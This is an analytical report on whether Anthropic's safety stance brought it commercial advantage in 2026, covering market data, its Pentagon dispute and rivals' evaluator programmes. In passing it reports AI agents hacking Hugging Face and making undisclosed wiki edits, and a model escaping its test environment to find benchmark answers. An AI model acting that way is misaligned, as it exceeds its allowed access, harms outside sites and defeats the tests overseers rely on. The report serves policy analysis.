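Mowshowitz, who read the S-1 closely, thought Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He thought it played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also thought it was telling investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement. On that reading, Anthropic expects to keep its customers by having more capable models. The S-1 does link one safety measure to customers'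 decisions, but that measure, the rule about retaining Fable data, put customers off.

If Anthropic said firmly that safety wins it business, that would still be a seller's opinion about its buyers. Its sales staff have better evidence, because they know what prospective customers ask about and often learn why a deal was lost. Outsiders would learn more from a summary of several thousand of these sales conversations than from any interview with the company's founders. The summary would be even more convincing if an outside auditor chose which deals to include.

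### When the models disappointed

Customers who are loyal to a brand should stay with it through a bad spell, and Anthropic had two in 2026. In the spring, Claude had frequent outages and tight usage limits, and users complained that its answers were getting worse. Ramp reported that adoption still rose by 3.8 percentage points in April. This looks like some kind of loyalty, though businesses that signed up that month may have decided to earlier. Even enthusiastic customers were considering alternatives. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, largely on Claude Code and another coding tool, and was already testing Codex, according to VentureBeat.

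The third quarter was harder on Anthropic. Mowshowitz writes that people disliked three successive versions of Opus, one of its main models, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (Chang, 2026) reports that by late August OpenAI was gaining ground in business spending, and demand for Fable 5, Anthropic's new flagship, had been lower than expected. Kharazian's explanation, reported in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026), was that developers liked OpenAI's latest products, while Fable suffered from its cost and its strict terms on storing data.

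Price mattered too. AI companies charge by the token, a small piece of text, and give discounts to customers who buy tokens in bulk. In September, The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* described Anthropic as strict about discounts once customers had used up the tokens they had bought, which gave OpenAI a chance to compete by being more flexible.

Few customers seem to have left Anthropic altogether, since its adoption share was almost 44% in July and slightly higher in October. But most of its customers also pay OpenAI, so a change in loyalty will appear in spending first, and spending on Anthropic almost stopped growing. In Menlo's survey a year earlier, only 11% of buyers had switched suppliers, but this is weak evidence of loyalty because customers can keep two suppliers and change how much they spend on each.

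This is mostly what one would expect if spending follows the best model and the best terms. But it doesn't isolate the effect of safety, because Anthropic's reputation for caution also suffered that quarter, when it disclosed its models' break-ins and raised its own risk rating. Some cautious customers may have held back for that reason, although neither Mowshowitz nor Kharazian mentions this, and rivals had similar incidents.

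AI agents offer a better test, because a business that lets an agent act inside its systems has more reason to want a careful supplier than one that uses a chatbot to draft emails. In an August survey of companies that build agents, 52 of the 75 that had OpenAI's platform used it as their main one, compared with 17 of the 45 that had Anthropic's (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). The samples are small, but the gap of 31 percentage points has a margin of error of about 18 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

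Anthropic did better on interest, with more companies considering its platform, relative to its number of users, than any other. Companies may have been drawn by its name but not persuaded to commit to its product. The platforms also differ in features and price, so the survey doesn't prove that buyers were indifferent to safety, but the result would be strange if safety were what they wanted most from a supplier of agents.

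### SpaceXAI's growth

SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, grew fastest in Ramp's data in October 2026. Caution is not its main selling point. The share of businesses paying SpaceXAI rose by 2.2 percentage points to 6.3%, while Anthropic's share rose by 1.1 points and OpenAI's did not change. Kharazian attributed SpaceXAI's growth to a good coding product, a popular agent and a lot of computing power. He thought the company was following Anthropic's path and could become "the next Anthropic".

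If two companies with different public images grow in the same way, the cause is more likely to be something they share. They share coding and agents, but not a reputation for caution. This is only weak evidence against safety as the main explanation of Anthropic's growth, because it rests on one month's gain by a company that started from 4.1%. Anthropic gained 4.9 points in February alone.

The comparison is also consistent with the modest form of the advantage version, which is that caution helps a company win customers, even if some companies win them without it. A fair comparison would require knowing how careful SpaceXAI is and how careful its customers believe it is. If they think it is as safe as Anthropic, we can't tell from their choice how much they value safety.

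SpaceXAI's rise could matter more for its effect on prices, which Kharazian expects a three-way race to push down further. Lower prices leave less money for precautions that customers don't pay for, so a test of whether Anthropic can afford its caution may be more informative in 2027 than it was in 2026.

### What is left of the two versions

These tests barely weaken the compatibility version, because it doesn't depend on why customers came. But for part of 2026 Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, so if a precaution drove some customers away, others could take their place. A company with spare capacity and a product no better than its rivals' would lose the revenue. Anthropic's example is therefore more relevant to rivals that are also short of capacity than to those competing for every contract.

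The tests only partly support the advantage version. Buyers want their data protected and their tools to be reliable, and a supplier that neglected either would probably lose sales. But there is little sign that they thought Anthropic much better than OpenAI on either count. The tests give no evidence that precautions to protect outsiders bring a commercial advantage, and one of them, the data-retention rule, is clearly a commercial disadvantage.

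Safety may also have won customers indirectly. Research on making models follow instructions could have produced better coding agents, and talented engineers who joined Anthropic because of its mission could have built better products than they would have elsewhere. In either case, customers would truthfully say that they came for the quality, so surveys of their motives would miss the role of safety. To test the effect of the research, Anthropic could train two versions of a small model, one with the safety work and one without, and let programmers try both without knowing which was which. The effect of the mission on hiring is harder to test. It is also harder for a rival to copy, because the rival would have to convince the same engineers that it was sincere about safety.

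### An experiment that would isolate safety

Market researchers often use choice experiments to find out what buyers will pay for one feature of a product. Each participant sees pairs of imaginary suppliers and picks one from each pair. The researcher varies the suppliers' price, coding ability, data protection and precautions to protect outsiders, each independently and at random. The researcher can then separate the effect of the precautions on people's choices from the effects of the other features.

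A common way to analyse the answers is to convert the share *p* of buyers who choose a supplier into log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), and assume that each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Suppose 55% of buyers choose the more careful supplier when two suppliers differ only in their precautions for outsiders, and 40% choose the one that costs 10% more when they differ only in price.

- Value of the precautions: ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) = 0.20
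- Effect of a 10% higher price: ln(0.40 ÷ 0.60) = −0.41
- Extra price buyers would accept for the precautions: 0.20 ÷ 0.41 × 10% = about 5%

The same method gives a rough estimate of how much of Anthropic's success safety could explain. Winning 70% of first-time buyers corresponds to log-odds of 0.85. If the precautions contributed 0.20, they would account for about a quarter of that lead. The 55% and 40% are invented, but an experiment could replace them with real figures at modest cost. A researcher would need roughly 780 independent choices to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true 55% from an even split.

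Half the participants should see the suppliers' real names and half should not. If precautions matter only when Anthropic's name is attached, buyers are responding to the brand. The participants should be people who sign contracts for AI, and some should receive real credit with the supplier they choose, because people spend more freely when the money is hypothetical.

Anthropic could run a more realistic version itself by sending its safety material to a randomly chosen half of its prospective customers and material about something else to the other half, then comparing how many in each group signed and how much they spent. That would measure how talking about safety affects sales, but to measure the effect of a precaution, the company would have to vary the precaution itself. It could do this fairly harmlessly with data protection, but it could not responsibly switch off the biology filters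 for half its customers.

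## The Pentagon dispute of 2026 as a worked example

Far more people heard about Anthropic's limits from its dispute with the US government in February 2026 than will read its sales material. The dispute's dates are precise, so we can check which changes came after Anthropic's refusal and which had already begun. But everyone heard the news at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare against.

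### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military had always banned the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts that neither side disputed.

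In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two restrictions. It had few other objections to military work, since its terms already allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis.

Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind, because the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. On weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, he argued only that today's models are too unreliable. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national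 defence and had offered to help make them more reliable.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD. The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations its product could support. A serious argument for that position is that elected governments, unlike Anthropic, answer to voters.

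### The deadline and the designation

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February and pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to it.

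At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, his under secretary was still emailing Amodei about contract wording and wrote that "we are very close here".

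The designation had a much narrower legal effect than Hegseth announced. The law he cited lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding forces, when an adversary might sabotage those systems. It doesn't let him bar a company from other agencies or forbid defence contractors to use its products in unrelated work. Amodei told customers this in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) and said the vast majority of them were unaffected.

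### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The Pentagon had used two laws, and challenges under them follow different routes, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

In California, Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on most points on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it publicly and denied the company a fair process. The Pentagon had feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, but Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot access a model once the military has installed it. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

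In April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion that the Pentagon had ordered under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 25 September, it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar Anthropic's products from defence work. The majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform some national security tasks.

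Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending at the start of December, so the exclusion from Pentagon work remained in force, although Lin had ruled against the wider bans.

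### What the refusal cost

Anthropic's growth in the months after the break easily satisfies the first of the four steps. The second step requires a real cost, and losing the Pentagon agreement was a small one. The agreement was worth no more than $100 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's $14 billion run-rate in February. It is also unclear when Anthropic lost it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of court cases, records that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts after the designation. But the government later argued in California that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts.

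The greater danger was that other customers would leave. More than a hundred businesses told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Many defence contractors began looking for ways to stop relying on Claude. Anthropic told the court that if the full ban took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars".

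That forecast deserves some suspicion, because Anthropic needed to show serious harm to win its case. But it could be right, and so could Amodei's seemingly contradictory assurance to customers in March. The assurance was about what the designation letter legally required, while the forecast was about what would happen if the government enforced everything Trump and Hegseth had announced.

The loss Anthropic's managers expected on 26 February is what matters for judging the company's sincerity. If they thought Hegseth was as likely as not to carry out his threat, and that doing so would cost them $2 billion in revenue that year, their expected loss was $1 billion, or about 7% of February's run-rate. These inputs are invented, but they put the expected loss from the refusal in the same range as the middle estimate for the delay of the Mythos models. The managers also faced legal dangers that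 are hard to price. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out.

The actual loss was probably much smaller, partly because Judge Lin intervened within a month. The government argued that Anthropic's rising valuation showed it had suffered no harm, but Lin answered that her temporary order had restored the company's position. A rival that looks only at Anthropic's growth could therefore underestimate how much the same refusal would cost a company that lost in court.

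### What Anthropic gained

City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash* reported that a "delete ChatGPT" campaign trended on social media after OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the break. That campaign and the endorsements from Katy Perry and Brian Schatz may have led many people to download Anthropic's app, but downloads are a poor measure of the commercial gain, because the app is free to install and Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses.

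Business adoption also seems to have risen with the dispute. In Ramp's payment data, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 4.9 percentage points in February, its largest monthly gain until then. OpenAI's share fell by 1.5 points, the largest monthly fall Ramp had recorded for any AI company. People who think the market rewarded the refusal often cite these figures.

The backlash against OpenAI can explain little of Anthropic's gain in February, because the break came on the afternoon of Friday 27 February, leaving only a Saturday before the month ended. For half of the gain to have come on those two days, businesses would have had to sign up at 13 times the rate of the previous 26 days. Anthropic's growth had also already sped up. Its share rose by an average of about 1.4 points a month in the eleven months to January. Anthropic's 70% win rate among first-time buyers also dates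 from February, so the backlash can explain little of that either.

The dispute may have helped a little before the break. Newspapers had covered it since January, and Amodei discussed autonomous weapons and surveillance with the New York Times on 12 February. But the refusal became national news only at the very end of February.

March is a better test. Anthropic's share rose from 24.4% in February to 34.4% in April, and 3.8 points of that rise came in April, so it must have gained about 6.2 points in March, 1.3 more than in February. If the dispute caused all of that difference, it gave Anthropic about 4% more business customers in the sample than it would otherwise have had. The effect on revenue was probably smaller, because new customers usually start small. Anthropic's growth might also have continued to accelerate without the dispute.

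OpenAI's figures show even less sign that businesses punished it. Its share fell by 2.1 points over March and April, more slowly than in February, before most customers could have heard about the agreement. Its revenue rose by about $1 billion from the first quarter to the second. Some people did leave ChatGPT in protest, but too few of them controlled company budgets to change Ramp's numbers much.

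The third step therefore holds easily in the compatibility version, because Anthropic refused a powerful customer and kept growing, but the only evidence for the advantage version is one good month.

### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. Two of these match Anthropic's limits. But OpenAI also agreed to let the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused.

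On 2 March, three days after the agreement, OpenAI announced stronger terms on surveillance.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement of 27 February | OpenAI's additions of 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even where it is legal | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, in line with existing law | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
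| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |
| Enforcement | By contract only | By contract, and through OpenAI's own filters, cloud service and staff | No use by intelligence agencies such as the NSA without a new agreement |

OpenAI argued that its agreement had more safeguards than Anthropic's, and it had a point about enforcement. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use. OpenAI planned to run its models on a cloud service with its own safety filters and to involve engineers with security clearance. It said that fully autonomous weapons would need a model installed on the weapon, which the agreement did not permit.

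But the wording is weaker than Anthropic's. Its weapons clause applies only where law or policy already requires human control. OpenAI said its contract fixed the relevant laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, told the San Antonio Observer that OpenAI had not been open enough for anyone to verify its claims, since the full contract was secret. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

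### Whether the refusal moved any rival

The terms added on 2 March brought OpenAI closer to Anthropic's position. They covered personal information bought from commercial sources, a gap in the law that Amodei had described four days earlier. But Anthropic had also warned the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and the terms' ban on *intentional* surveillance doesn't clearly cover that.

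This is the best evidence in the episode for the fourth step, that rivals become more cautious as a result. But OpenAI became more cautious only after taking the work on terms that Anthropic had rejected. Before February, OpenAI had avoided classified work because it thought its safeguards weren't ready. Compared with that position, it ended the episode doing more military work, under a new set of limits.

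Anthropic's commercial success can hardly have caused the change. OpenAI rewrote its terms over a weekend, before anyone could know whether the refusal had won or lost business customers. Altman said in a post quoted by Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the company had been trying to calm the dispute but that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". He was under pressure from users and his own staff. Nearly 900 employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter urging their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands together. The letter said the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", which is a fair description of a prisoner's dilemma.

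A company's example can therefore influence rivals through employees and public embarrassment without showing them that a cautious company can succeed commercially. This kind of influence suits Anthropic's broader strategy, but it fades more easily than influence through profit. Altman could satisfy many critics with better wording, and according to The Intercept (2026), OpenAI's explanations that week only raised more questions about what it would do for the government.

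There is less evidence of what managers at Google and xAI thought. Both companies had received agreements like Anthropic's in July 2025. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, while OpenAI wrote that several other leading developers generally shared its limits. Neither Hegseth nor OpenAI named the companies. Both statements could be true, because a company can disapprove of a use without telling the customer. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but in a personal capacity. OpenAI itself told the government that it opposed the designation.

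Rivals could also have drawn the opposite lesson. Lin concluded the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Trade associations told her their members feared the government would treat them the same way, without any findings or process. Anthropic argued similarly in its request for a rehearing, saying the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the ruling stands, a cautious executive at another company may decide to keep objections private.

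### A rewarded sacrifice or a lucky accident

Supporters of Anthropic can cite the dispute as evidence for the race to the top, arguing that the company risked billions of dollars over a principle, prospered, and pushed its main competitor into writing better terms. Sceptics can answer that Anthropic lost a small contract and gained a lot of publicity it did nothing to earn, because Trump and Hegseth chose to turn a contract dispute into national news.

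The Pentagon also accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for public relations. The record mostly contradicts this. The two bans were in Anthropic's military terms long before the dispute, and Amodei defended them in private emails from December, repeatedly offering to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Although he also argued his case in public during the talks, a company that wanted only publicity would not have needed to spend months seeking an agreement.

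So the refusal is fairly good evidence that Anthropic meant what it said. It is much weaker evidence that refusing is profitable, because hardly any refusals become famous, and routine ones, such as Claude's biology filter turning a customer away, don't attract new customers. Suppose a company turns down ten requests worth $100 million each, and one of those refusals makes headlines and brings in $500 million of new business. The company gains a net $400 million from the famous refusal but loses $500 million from the policy as a whole. A rival that studied only the famous case would copy the policy and lose money.

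Anthropic's position at the frontier may have protected it too. In April, while the Pentagon was still defending the designation, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using it. This supports Amodei's argument that a company has to be among the leaders for its caution to matter. A smaller developer with an ordinary model might have lost its government business without officials seeking to work with it again.

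### Limits on use and limits on capability

Refusing a military use is also different from the caution that AI safety researchers most want to see. Anthropic limited what one customer could do with a model that Anthropic had already built. It did not delay the model, test it more thoroughly or slow down the next one. Within hours, the Pentagon had an agreement to obtain a similar model elsewhere. Strict terms at one company reduce the danger only if other suppliers insist on them too, or if the buyer badly needs that company's product.

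The two kinds overlap where Amodei objects to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability, since a model that misjudges a target is dangerous whoever deploys it. The surveillance limit is mainly meant to stop governments from abusing power. A company could enforce both limits perfectly and still release a model that helps someone make a virus.

The public also finds military limits easier to understand. Most people have an opinion about killer robots and government spying, but few could say whether a developer's tests for dangerous biological knowledge are adequate, so a company that drops such a test will rarely provoke a campaign to delete its app. OpenAI's change of terms is therefore a reason to expect rivals to respond when a visible refusal embarrasses them. It gives little reason to expect them to copy a costly delay or slower research, because their users wouldn't complain and their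 sales wouldn't fall if they were less cautious than a competitor.

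## How to tell whether rivals copied the caution or only the business

OpenAI rewrote its Pentagon terms under pressure from its users and staff, so we can learn little from that episode about how a rival reacts to Anthropic's sales. Step 4 of the demonstration claim, which concerns those sales, predicts that executives at rival companies will see a careful competitor making money, decide that they too can be more careful and still make money, and act on it. A plain market account predicts that they will respond to a competitor's success with coding tools by building their own, going after the same customers and cutting their prices.

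Rivals can copy both the business and the caution, so proof that they copied the business doesn't show that they ignored the caution. We need to look separately for evidence that they copied the caution. If a rival has become more careful, we also need to ask whether Anthropic's success contributed, since the rival may have been responding to an accident or trying to head off a new law.

### What rivals copied from the business

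OpenAI grew by selling mostly to consumers, while Anthropic sold coding tools to companies. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reported that by early November 2026 OpenAI's president was boasting that most of its revenue came from businesses. The Straits Times credited OpenAI's recovery in the third quarter to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and agents that automate customers' work. OpenAI made those cuts while losing $10.9 billion a quarter, so it evidently wanted business customers badly.

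Moonshot AI, a Beijing company whose models anyone can download, is chasing the same market. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noticed in the footnotes that Moonshot had run its model mostly inside Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. SpaceXAI's growth in October also came from coding and agents.

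Rivals don't copy everything Anthropic does. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February, an idea Altman had once called "unsettling", and carried on after Anthropic mocked the idea in Super Bowl commercials. OpenAI might have turned to business customers even without Anthropic's example, because it had a good model to sell and companies have large budgets. But Anthropic had shown, as any successful company might, how much businesses would pay for coding tools.

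### How rivals and investors explain the success

If rivals thought safety had won Anthropic its customers, we might expect some of them to say so. The usual explanation for Anthropic's success is coding, which is the one given by Landymore and by the investors at Menlo Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz. The Straits Times' account of OpenAI's recovery doesn't mention safety. Dubach, who writes for investors, calls safety a constraint on Anthropic rather than a "moat", or lasting competitive advantage, because safety exposes the company to legal fights, slows some products and rules out some customers.

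In September, Altman backed Amodei's call to slow the improvement of AI models. He said the shift towards safety would have a cost but was worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). That motive is partly commercial, since a public that loses confidence could turn against the whole industry. But he didn't cite Anthropic's sales as proof that OpenAI could bear the cost.

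Anyone at OpenAI who told a reporter that Claude sells because it is safer would be advertising Claude, so executives have a good reason not to say it. Board papers and internal emails would be better evidence than public statements, but outsiders usually see them only after a leak or a lawsuit.

### When a matching move proves nothing

A false positive occurs when a rival acts after Anthropic but for its own reasons. That can easily happen in a year with as many alarming incidents as 2026. Suppose each of three rivals has an independent 30% chance of announcing a new safety measure in any month, whatever Anthropic does. The chance that at least one of them announces something in the two months after an Anthropic announcement is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%, so anyone looking for followers will usually find one.

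Counting only the same measure removes most of these coincidences. If each rival has a 2% chance a month of announcing that measure, the figure drops to 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. An exact match can still have a common cause, though. When a scandal pushes every company towards the same remedy, they will all adopt it within weeks of one another, and one will be first even if the others didn't copy it.

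### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The strongest candidate for a cautious practice that rivals copied is the use of embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside an AI company and examine its models and safety practices.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | METR publishes tests of GPT-4 and Claude, done in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| July 2026 | OpenAI discloses that its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models |
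| Early September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning |
| 12 September | Amodei promises embedded evaluators, and Altman promises the same |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that a METR team has started work |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces agreements with four organisations |

Amodei committed Anthropic to outside evaluation without waiting for anyone else. Evaluators would have a permanent place in its offices and see whatever its own risk assessors see, and Anthropic would have no editorial say over what they published (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The same day, Altman called it a great idea and said OpenAI would do it too (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right".

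Altman was answering Amodei by name, so this was no coincidence. But he can't have been following evidence that the precaution worked commercially, because no frontier company had yet tried it in that form. Nobody knew whether permanent evaluators would slow a company down, leak its secrets or worry its customers. Altman copied a promise, much as players in the race experiment copied their opponent's last move.

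He had other reasons to make it. The Hugging Face attack had embarrassed OpenAI, and researchers then discovered that the company had not disclosed that its agents had earlier made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki. The attack also strengthened the case for this particular remedy. Outsiders had usually tested a model shortly before its release, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier in development. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks. Ough's *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (2026) suggested that inspectors might spare the companies pressure from legislators.

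By November, OpenAI was giving a different reason for its programme. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company presented the programme as meeting the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and did not mention Altman's promise. Companies that signed the accord, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

Outside testing was not new to OpenAI either. The company says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists at least nine evaluations done in partnership with OpenAI and at least five with Anthropic. The earliest dates from March 2023, when almost no businesses were paying for Claude.

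Commercial success may still have helped indirectly, though at most by getting Anthropic a hearing. METR and others had been arguing for well over a year that testing a model just before release was not enough, and OpenAI did not promise employee-like access until one of its main competitors did. Altman might have ignored the same proposal from a company with a hundredth of Anthropic's sales. That fits Amodei's argument that a careful company has more influence at the frontier. But the summer's incidents came between the evaluators' arguments and Altman's promise, so either the incidents or Anthropic's standing could have prompted it.

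### What OpenAI delivered

Promises about safety are weak evidence of caution until a company carries them out. Ough recalls that OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" safety unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year.

Anthropic gave six METR staff roughly the same access as its own risk teams. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) compares them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories.

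*Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes OpenAI's version, which involves more organisations and tighter limits. Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, will spend four months at the company. Transluce, a research group, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought its role looked a lot like contract work.

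Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI answered that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

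Mowshowitz was glad the programme existed, since he thought nobody had forced OpenAI to start it and the partners were credible. But he also thought it clearly fell short of what Altman had promised. Anthropic's own record also has flaws. It had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November report on AI research at the company, although three weeks earlier it had described only narrow categories of redaction.

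OpenAI matched the promise within hours and delivered part of it 65 days later. It probably held back the rest because full access seemed too costly or too risky. If Anthropic keeps growing through 2027 with METR's staff in its offices, OpenAI will have evidence that a company can grant full access and still grow. If OpenAI then gives assessors access to its Slack and lets them talk to anyone they like, without a new scandal or law to explain the change, that will be good evidence for the demonstration claim.

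### Moonshot's training data

When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, it said it had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. It said it did this because it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported. Weights are the files that make up a trained model. Once people have downloaded them, the developer can't monitor how they use the model or take it back.

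Moonshot also measured how much the cuts reduced the model's ability. On an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed 9.5 points of a possible 57.2-point gain, or about a sixth. Moonshot reported a score of 85.7% for a competing open model from DeepSeek, so the cuts took Kimi from above that competitor to below it.

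The sacrifice probably cost little money. The model lost points on a test of the dangerous skill itself, but it still came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 at ordinary coding. Security firms might miss the extra hacking ability, but few other customers would.

Several things besides Anthropic could explain the decision. Constantin reports that in August Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, and that in July the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. A week before the release, China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware. That proposal could hardly have caused the decision by itself, because Moonshot had to choose its training data well before then, though it may have known the proposal was coming.

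Moonshot also used a different method from Anthropic's. Anthropic runs Claude on servers that it or its partners control, so it can filter requests and watch for misuse. Moonshot loses that control when it publishes its model's weights, so it has to act against misuse during training.

Anthropic's success may even have contributed to the danger. Maier reports that Moonshot's models became steadily better at exploiting software as the company scaled up the later stages of training, partly because general training data contained security material. A company that trains a model to match Claude at coding will probably also make it better at hacking. If Anthropic's sales led Moonshot to compete on coding, they contributed to the jump from 33.3%, and Moonshot's caution reversed only a small part of that jump.

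Moonshot also made K3.1 Pro more reliable, cutting the share of false claims on its own stress test from 23.4% to 8.3%. Customers pay for that kind of safety, so Moonshot had a commercial reason to pursue it whether or not Anthropic existed.

### Rivals that advertise looser limits

If the demonstration claim is right, rivals should tighten their limits as Anthropic prospers. But in the reply to Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei said that competitors compete with Anthropic by advertising looser limits on biology than Claude's.

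Anthropic's growth makes this tactic more tempting. If its filters turned away customers who would have added 1% to its revenue, that business would have been worth $14 million to a rival in the third quarter of 2025 and $170 million a year later, because Anthropic's revenue had grown twelvefold. Rivals can pick up little business from a small company's strict policy, but the same policy at the market leader can bring them enough revenue to fund a sales campaign.

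Amodei was defending Anthropic's sacrifices when he wrote this, so it suited him to describe the filters as costly. But anyone can check the advertisements. It is harder to tell whether a rival that offers looser limits is less careful. Mowshowitz, who thinks well of many of Anthropic's safety decisions, called its biology filtering "crazy aggressive". A competitor with a more precise filter could refuse fewer legitimate scientists while stopping just as many dangerous requests, and its salespeople would describe that as looser too. Testers can find out by sending both companies' models the same harmless and dangerous requests and counting how many of each kind they refuse.

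Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI has moved away from Anthropic on policy and stopped supporting export controls. Amodei counts support for those controls among the positions that cost Anthropic money.

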